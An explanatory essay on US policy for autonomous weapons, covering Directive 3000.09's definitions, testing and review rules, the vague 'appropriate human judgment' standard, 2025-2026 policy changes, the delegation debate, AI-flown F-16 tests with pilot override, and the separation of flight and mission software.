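The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what the human has to do. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. If the operator can also stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous.

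Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. After a weapon's initial operational tests, developers must test later changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Developers must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require new tests.

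Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review if it goes beyond what the officials approved. This resembles a staged grant of authority, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for advancing. It requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability.

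Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would seem to qualify, although the mistakes of 2003 involved this kind of weapon. It would still have to meet the testing requirements. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review when there is an urgent military need.

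These duties are fairly concrete, but the public can see little of how officials carry them out. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked how the Pentagon was applying the new review process, but the department stayed quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is less concrete. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander who chooses the weapon, area, time limit and type of target may have exercised enough judgment, depending on the circumstances.

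The phrase dates from the original 2012 directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations and that the 2023 revision kept it unchanged. A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) saw it as a missed opportunity to remove the ambiguity.

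Leaving the appropriate level of judgment vague is useful because stopping a missile approaching a ship requires different judgment from attacking a vehicle in a town. It also makes compliance hard to check. An inspector can ask whether developers tested a software change, but to assess whether an operator had an appropriate level of judgment, the inspector would first need standards for how much time the operator had to decide, what information they saw and whether they could realistically refuse.

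### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave colonels and Navy captains more freedom to buy and test small drones, but his memorandum did not rewrite Directive 3000.09. In 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, in memorandum NSPM-11. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, so the duties in the 2023 text may already have changed.

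Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth, he quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had adequately analysed the risks to American forces. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily introduced weapons to cause such incidents, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained the letter and reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a more limited update, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

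Meanwhile, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). On 2 December, Vincent reported that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### How much to delegate

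Supporters of wider delegation point first to speed. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have seconds to respond to each, and a person who had to approve every shot would let some missiles through. An enemy can also jam the radio link to a drone, so a weapon that needs approval can't fire when its owner most wants to use it. They also cite workload. If examining a target takes a minute, 20 drones that each propose one every ten minutes would keep two operators fully occupied. And people make mistakes, especially when tired or frightened, so requiring a human decision does not guarantee a better one.

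Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war. These laws forbid attacks on civilians, on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying them requires interpreting what people are doing and weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common measure. A person who makes the decision can also answer for it. An engineering argument for human judgment is that one software fault can affect every copy of a weapon within the same hour, while human operators are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

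The case for delegation is strongest where the target is a machine that behaves distinctively and few civilians are nearby, as with a missile approaching a ship at sea. The Patriot losses show that identification can fail even in a task that seems similar. The case is weakest in a town, where a truck may carry ammunition or a family. Requiring a human to decide would help there only if the rule also guaranteed that person enough time and a source of information other than the weapon's own classification. Otherwise, operators could approve more mistaken attacks like the one that destroyed the Tornado.

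### F-16s flown by AI

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began testing AI control on modified F-16s in 2026. The aircraft belong to the VENOM programme and follow earlier work on the X-62A, which was also used for the safety-filter tests. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that test flights began in June at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to check that the aircraft worked properly with the added equipment. An AI agent began flying them about a month later.

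A pilot sits in the cockpit of the modified F-16 throughout the flight and monitors the AI agent. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. The added equipment connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, so that software's protections presumably still apply when the agent is flying.

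The June flights tested the modified aircraft, and in the July flights the pilots checked whether the flight and mission systems met the test objectives. Meeting those objectives shows that the installation works, but not how often the agent makes a dangerous choice or how quickly a pilot notices one. To measure that, the team would need to record every time a pilot took back control, the reason, and how much time was left. Test pilots on short, planned flights are also unusually alert, so their reaction times would be a poor guide to those of an ordinary pilot several hours into a patrol.

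### Flight software and mission software

An uncrewed combat aircraft has no pilot on board to take back control, so its designers divide its software into two parts. Flight-critical software keeps the aircraft stable, moves its control surfaces and holds it within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can fly safely. Mission autonomy software decides where to go and how to use the sensors and work with other aircraft. It sends the flight software requests, such as a heading or a speed, which the flight software carries out as far as the envelope allows. If the mission software crashes, the flight software can make the aircraft circle or return to base.

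The US Air Force has separated mission software from flight software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will accompany crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two designs, while other companies supply the mission software through an interface that the government controls. As with other constraint layers, the Air Force can update tactics or change supplier without repeating all the work on the flight software, provided that the mission software cannot bypass the interface.

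Keeping an aircraft within its flight envelope does not ensure that its target is lawful. The envelope's limits on speed, height and load concern only the aircraft, which can attack a hospital without exceeding any of them. Engineers can add some limits that a weapon can check, such as a permitted area, a time after which it must not attack, or a signal showing that an authorised person has approved the release. These would reliably enforce a human decision even if it were mistaken, so an attack on a hospital would pass every check if the commander's map marked the hospital as a barracks.
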